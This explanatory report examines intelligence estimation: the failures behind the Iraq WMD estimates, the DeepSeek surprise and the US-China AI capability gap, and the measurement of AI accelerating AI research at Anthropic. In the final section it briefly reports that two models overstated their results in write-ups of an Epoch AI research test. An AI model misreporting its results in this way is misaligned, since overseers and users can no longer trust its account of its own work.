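In early 2002 analysts estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stock at 10 to 100 metric tons. By October they had raised the estimate to between 100 and 500, largely because satellite photographs showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, that so much traffic meant the army already had these weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more within the past year.

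Each inference depended on the one before. If analysts had been 80 percent sure of the first, and 80 percent sure of each later one assuming the previous one was true, the chance that all three were right would have been about 51 percent. The commission calls building one inference on another "layering," and criticizes the agencies for failing to carry the uncertainty in each inference into the next.

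In March 2002 American satellites began photographing suspected Iraqi weapons sites far more often, including depots they had rarely covered before. Many analysts did not know this, so when they saw more trucks they thought Iraq was moving more weapons, though the traffic may not have increased. Investigators later concluded that the work at one of the most suspicious depots had been ordinary maintenance and supply. Similarly, a government that starts watching a rival's AI data centers more closely will see more activity even if nothing there has changed.

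### Concealment and the empty search

Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, analysts could explain away almost any evidence that it had none. They suggested that the wall in the Curveball photographs was a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Several human sources reported before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. One source said Iraq would not admit it had no such weapons because doing so would be like committing suicide in the Middle East.

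The same reasoning appears in the estimate itself, in which the agencies stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programs. Warning readers that a rival may be hiding something is sensible, but the agencies had assumed that the programs existed, so they treated gaps in their knowledge as a sign that the programs were larger than they looked.

The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have concluded Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program only if a well-placed, reliable human source had given them specific information to that effect. They had no such source, and the commission doubted that even a member of Saddam's inner circle would have settled the matter. The analysts had in practice set a standard of proof that Iraq could not meet.

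Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. American analysts thought Saddam had let them in partly to avoid an attack and partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons. Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for the weapons, by contrast thought Iraq's willingness to admit inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it did not have large stockpiles (PBS, 2004).

Before the invasion, inspectors reported finding no evidence of stockpiles or revived programs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. They also said they could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons. Analysts had long attributed failed searches to concealment. In one memo, the CIA told a senior policymaker that inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" during the 1990s indicated that the mobile plants were well hidden.

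A failed search should have lowered the analysts' confidence somewhat, even if Iraq was skilled at hiding things. For example, if they were 90 percent sure Iraq had weapons, and inspectors had an even chance of finding any that existed, one failed search should have left them about 82 percent sure, and a second of the same quality about 69 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but any failed search that had some chance of success should lower confidence. A stock of chemicals is much easier to hide than the missile bases that analysts looked for in 1960, so the inspectors' failure was weaker evidence that there was nothing to find, but it was still evidence. The agencies nevertheless repeated their estimate of 100 to 500 tons in January 2003.

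### What Saddam had done

After the invasion, a large American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country and questioned its former leaders. According to the Acronym Institute, David Kay, its first head, reported in October 2003 that the group had found remnants of programs but no weapons. Duelfer succeeded him and published the group's main report a year later.

In the summer of 1991, after inspections proved unexpectedly thorough, Saddam ordered Kamil to secretly destroy hidden weapons. Iraq kept few records of the destruction and could not prove it had happened when it later told the truth. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt the weapons programs.

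According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Duelfer report, Saddam's main goal from 1991 was to end UN sanctions while keeping his regime secure. He hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions were gone. To that extent the State Department's dissenters were right about his intentions, and the majority was wrong to think he was already acting on them.

Saddam Hussein also had reasons to keep his enemies uncertain about his weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s war, and that his unconventional weapons had deterred the United States from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Iran remained his main concern. He wanted the UN to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to suspect that he had not, so he cooperated with inspectors enough to argue for an end to sanctions but not enough to reveal how weak he was. His government denied having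 banned weapons but behaved as if it had them, whereas Nikita Khrushchev had openly boasted of missiles he did not have.

Even Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some still believed in March 2003 that he was holding some back. This account of his motives relies heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to play down their own part. Duelfer's team checked what they said against captured documents where it could. The physical evidence that the weapons were gone is much stronger than the evidence about Saddam's motives.

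American analysts knew that sanctions threatened Saddam Hussein's rule. Yet in twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether he might have destroyed his weapons to escape them. The National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia, the government's senior analyst for the region, told the commission that it would have been very hard to publish that idea, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

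### The dispute over politicization

The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. Analysts unanimously told the commission that they had believed what they wrote, and a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had also found no such case, although he thought no analysts in the agency's history had faced such heavy demands for work.

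The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes a footnote in which the commission says its charter covered alleged pressure on the intelligence agencies but not policymakers' use of the intelligence. The Arms Control Association notes that administration officials made definite public statements about Iraqi weapons that left out the qualifications in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). It also reports that three Democratic senators claimed officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgments.

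Political scientist Robert Jervis blames the failure mostly on analysis. His *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) argues that analysts believed Iraq had weapons chiefly because it was plausible. Saddam had built and used such weapons, lied about them and obstructed inspectors, and it was hard to see why he would endure sanctions if he had nothing to hide. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, reached similar conclusions. Jervis doubts that outsiders can easily tell whether policymakers are checking analysts' work or pressuring them. But he points out that the administration pushed hardest for evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, and that the CIA largely resisted that pressure.

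Joshua Rovner, who also studies intelligence and policy, puts more emphasis on politics in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need to win over critics. The Bush administration was in that position in the fall of 2002. In Rovner's view, its pressure helped turn cautious estimates into confident ones and discouraged the agencies from reconsidering when inspectors found nothing.

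Paul Pillar, who held the Near East post at the time of the estimate, argued in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He wrote that analysts knew which answers would be welcome, and that this could influence their work without anyone giving an order. But the holder of the Near East post also told the commission that he did not see how analysts could have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence they had.

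The dates help separate these explanations. The biological estimate began to rise in 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball's reports arrived. The debate about the tubes began in early 2001, before the September 11 attacks and long before the push for war. Pressure for an invasion therefore cannot have caused either error, but it better explains why the agencies later failed to reconsider and why qualifications disappeared.

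The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before anyone requested the secret estimate. When staff later tried to make the two match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the public paper, which made its judgments sound more certain. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording that appears only in the secret version.

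The evidence hardest to reconcile with the commission's conclusion comes from the Department of Energy. One of its analysts said that nobody had pressured the department to agree that Iraq's nuclear program had restarted, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. The commission had considered a definition of politicization that covers anticipation as well as pressure. The analyst's remark seems to describe anticipation, though in one department and on a judgment that most of the other agencies shared.

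### How far better analysis could have gone

Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion. Careful analysts would have set Curveball aside, recognized the tubes as rocket parts and treated the trucks as ambiguous. They would still have had Saddam's record, his obstruction of inspectors and the weapons Iraq could not account for. From these they could reasonably have concluded that he probably had some chemical or biological weapons, while admitting they had almost no direct evidence.

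The commission largely agreed. It thought analysts should have been "less wrong" and much more open about how little they knew, though it did not blame them for suspecting Iraq. The nuclear judgment might have changed the most. Without the tubes, little remained to show that Iraq had restarted its program, and the State Department's bureau had already found the evidence inadequate.

An estimate that expressed more doubt might not have prevented the war. Pillar thinks the administration's decision did not depend on intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and senators, not the White House, had requested the estimate. More doubt could have mattered more to Congress, which voted to authorize force less than two weeks after the agencies finished the estimate. Powell, who was cutting doubtful claims from his speech until the night before he gave it, would probably have cut the claim about mobile laboratories.

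## DeepSeek and the gap between American and Chinese AI, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivaled one of the best from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. The release surprised American officials, although DeepSeek had hidden far less than the Soviet Union or Iraq had. It had been publishing its methods for about a year and had mentioned the new model in a paper nearly four weeks earlier.

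That paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), described V3, a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as leading American models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that training it had cost $5.576 million. The January model, R1, was built on V3 and worked through problems step by step before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. Both DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers.

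Investors paid little attention to the training cost for a month. Then, on 27 January, the American chip designer Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that good AI would need far fewer chips. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry, and others called it a "Sputnik moment".

In April 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organization, rejected the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik before a House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). He argued that Sputnik had been a leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American frontier and relied on American chips.

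### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
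| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers one successful training run, which would have taken 2,048 chips about 57 days. DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. Even the $10,000 for the last stage is incomplete, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason and did not count the cost of developing that model.

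Experiments can add a good deal to the cost of a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, describes how its developers chose one setting for one stage of training by trying four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. They reported how long their work took because a single dollar figure hides costs like these.

The $5.6 million figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but the calculation relies on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used.

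V3 was also cheap by American standards. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 took about eleven times as many chip-hours to train, on better chips, and performed no better. Fist estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. DeepSeek had made a real advance in efficiency, but many people compared the cost of its final training run with the entire budgets of American companies. At the same $2 per chip-hour, renting 50,000 chips for a year would cost about $880 million.

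### Public signs and official surprise

The Cipher Brief opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that American intelligence agencies could have seen DeepSeek coming. In 2023, the year the company was founded, Chinese media published admiring profiles that described its pursuit of AGI and its new office in Beijing's technology district. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) toward computing costs. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had also written about DeepSeek several times.

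Some of these signs look more telling in hindsight than they were. Many Chinese startups had ambitious founders, local subsidies and flattering press, so an agency that flagged them all would have raised many false alarms.

DeepSeek's technical papers were better evidence. V3's two main methods for saving computation had already worked in V2, which the company published in May 2024. An analyst who understood the papers therefore had more than seven months to notice that DeepSeek was becoming unusually efficient. In November the company also put a preview of its reasoning model online.

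The Cipher Brief reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, along with many leading American AI developers, said DeepSeek surprised them. But some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as fall 2024. Intelligence agencies' assessments are mostly classified, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts missed DeepSeek, underrated it, or wrote a warning that nobody read.

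On the public evidence, this was a missed warning, but not clearly an error by analysts. DeepSeek had posted the most useful information online, so collection was hardly the problem, but the agencies may have lacked people who could interpret it. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers must also clear bureaucratic hurdles before they can talk to experts at American companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection.

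The US government was also slow to check DeepSeek's claims. Fist testified that the first American reaction was "informed only by DeepSeek's analysis of its capabilities". Anyone could download the models, so the government could test them itself, as it never could with a Soviet missile. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, published an evaluation at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1's release. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

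The government has since become much faster. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and a week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### The dispute over chips

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export controls. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023.

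Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had many more chips than it admitted. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. He gave no evidence. A week later SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought that only around 10,000 were H100s and that the rest were H800s and the weaker H20s, which were still legal to export.

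The two estimates give the same total, but Wang's would mean that DeepSeek had evaded export controls on a huge scale, while SemiAnalysis's would mean that it could have bought most of its chips legally and used H100s legally by renting them in data centers outside China. Neither estimate contradicts the V3 report, because the 2,048 chips it lists were those used in one training run, about 4 percent of a stock of 50,000.

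Later evidence narrowed the dispute without ending it. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek acknowledged in a *Nature* paper on R1 that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in early experiments.

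DeepSeek therefore had more chips than the 2,048 in the V3 report, but the public evidence does not show how many it obtained illegally, if any. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The data make large-scale smuggling more believable but do not identify the buyers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

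### Estimates of the gap in 2026

The capability gap is the time by which one country's best models trail another's. The table lists several estimates of this gap for models that companies had released.

| Source | What it compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
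| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Z.ai, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, on coding | 2 months or less |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed models, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single index. CAISI also combines tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covers a model from the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. The October estimate, from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, compares open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

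In their March 2026 annual threat assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), the American intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They also wrote that China was spreading the use of AI "at scale", helped by its large pool of talent, its data and government money.

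Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030", according to New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option*. US intelligence agencies had described much the same goal in 2025. These statements rank China's capability and describe its intention, but they don't include an estimate of how many months China is behind. The agencies may have a classified estimate, since they give policymakers more information in private.

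### Why the answers differ

Developers choose which test results to publish, and usually choose flattering ones. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to its own tests in advance, and found that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which was then one of the newest American models.

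| Test | Are the tasks public? | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school math (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

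V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the two tests with hidden tasks. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it equally good at new problems. But V4 Pro also did badly on the public hacking test, so hidden tasks can't fully explain where it fell behind. Both models scored close to perfect on the math test, so that test could show little difference between them.

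CAISI combines such results into one score per model by treating models like students and tasks like exam questions. It estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task, such that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). It then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

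Converting a difference in ability into months adds uncertainty, because companies release new models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the trailing model with a leading model that scores just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines through the data. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, had come out five months earlier, while GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, was more than eight months old. The score itself was also uncertain. Epoch AI gave K2.6 a range of 148 to 159, which included the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a model released three days after K2.6.

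Some published estimates give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent. A small percentage can still mean a delay of many months if the tests are too easy to separate the best models.

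Opinions about Kimi K3 varied even more. It ranked above every American model except the two newest on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had "caught up in frontier AI". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

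K3 trailed much further on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never got as far as running arbitrary code, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

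One possible reason for such uneven results is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is normal, and DeepSeek used it to train V3 on R1's answers, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Thezvi believes that Moonshot trained K3 partly by distillation, and that K3 probably does better on tests than in practical work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation for K3's weakness at hacking.

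Copying makes the gap a poor measure of what a rival could do alone. A company that depends on American models can stay close behind them for years without being able to overtake them, and may fall back if it loses access. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

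### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies finish models before they release them, and the delay may differ between countries. Fist estimated that V3 was eight months behind, counting from when Anthropic reportedly finished training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we count from Sonnet's release in June 2024, the gap is six months.

The gap between the best models inside American and Chinese companies equals the gap between their released models, plus the American delay before release, minus the Chinese delay. Suppose released Chinese models are six months behind. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the internal gap is nine months. If American companies wait one month and Chinese companies four, it is three months. Outsiders know little about either delay, and a government could change them by restricting releases for security reasons,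 even if the technology stayed the same.

Most independent estimates from 2026 put the gap between released models at four to eight months, but none of them measures progress toward automated AI research. CAISI tests hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These skills help with AI research, but a model's score does not show how much the model speeds up a company's researchers. That also depends on how the company uses the model, what private tools it has built, and how many chips it can spare for experiments. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, but these shares do not show what companies do with their chips.

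If AI does speed up research, a gap of the same number of months will also represent a larger difference in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then by about 15 points in less than seven months, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds data, but the pace seems to have doubled. A Chinese company that stayed six months behind throughout would have ended the year with about twice as many points to make up as before.

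## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research, 2026

A government trying to judge how close a rival is to runaway AI self-improvement would have to estimate how much AI already speeds up the rival's research, and whether that speedup will lead to further speedups. In the fall of 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic with the company's help. After eleven weeks its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

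### The runaway condition

When AI does AI research, better software leads to more research, and whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast further improvements get harder to find. Researchers describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency (the work the same chips can do) doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many AI researchers, whose work then yields r more doublings. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

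In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first takes four months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 months | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total would never exceed 14 months, however many doublings followed. In practice, progress would reach some physical limit first.

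*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from past growth. It assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the borderline value. Other estimates of efficiency growth give very different values of r. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort tripled, r would be about 2.1, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings and a threefold increase is about 1.6.

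AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also consider how much a better model adds to research effort and how much capability a model gains from better software. They calculate that, with r at 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9 percent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

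The next table repeats that calculation for the published growth estimates they collect, again assuming that research effort grows threefold a year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What it covers | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
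| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

At 9 percent, the loop would already sustain itself under the highest estimate but not the other three. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the productivity gain has been rising.

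### Chips for experiments

An AI system may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If researchers could write code ten times as fast but had no more chips, many of their experiments would wait in a queue.

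How badly this would slow the loop depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing them more carefully. One study tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but the result was inconclusive. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, accept that experiments could be a bottleneck but argue that better algorithms have made them cheaper, which could ease the shortage.

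Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall, which at first would look much the same as the start of a runaway process. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, for example, that efficiency can at most double. AI might also get better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, while people are still needed to choose what to study. In a July note, two METR researchers who co-wrote the economics paper said that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

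### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more evidence than a foreign government could expect to collect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

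METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline requests for data and remove confidential information from the published report.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

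| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from varying other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

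All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Anthropic's models may have improved more slowly at work without a clear right answer, which includes much of research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the speedup (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

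Readers can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what they covered. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that judgment too.

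### Twelve times faster at work

In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

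AI capability depends on both software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

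Cotra's calculation shows that the poll and METR's estimate could both be right, but it can't confirm either because it relies on a guess about how much labor and experiments matter. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. A government that intercepted a message from a rival's engineers boasting that they worked 12 times as fast could easily overestimate the rival's progress.

The amount of code engineers add is easy to count, but it may overstate how far AI speeds up research. By mid-2026, each Anthropic engineer was adding roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR (2026) pointed out in July that AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same job, and that much of the new code may be worth little.

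Controlled trials are also getting harder to run. METR had been comparing how fast software developers worked with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers were leaving some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August, in a report on the risks of its models. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup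 of 1.97.

According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speedup as roughly two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but a reader who knew only that the speedup was below two might have assumed a comfortable margin.

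According to Cotra, Anthropic meets its threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told securities regulators that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

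METR and Anthropic had seen much of the same evidence. METR thought the pace had probably doubled already, while Anthropic said only that it expected it to double. A foreign analyst who learned that the company had crossed a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" could mistake Anthropic's forecast for a measurement.

### AI working alone

In October, a month before METR published its assessment, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes how Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so anyone who read only those would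 have overestimated their research ability.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar test, in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests are consistent with METR's findings, because METR mostly studied AI helping people, and AI can greatly speed up a researcher's coding while still being bad at deciding what to try. The tests are evidence that those models were not close to running the whole research cycle alone, but they covered only three research problems, and newer models have appeared since. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both had prior knowledge of the human method,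 so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

### Forecasts a decade apart

People who follow AI research closely still disagree about what comes next. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently expected progress to take much longer, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent.

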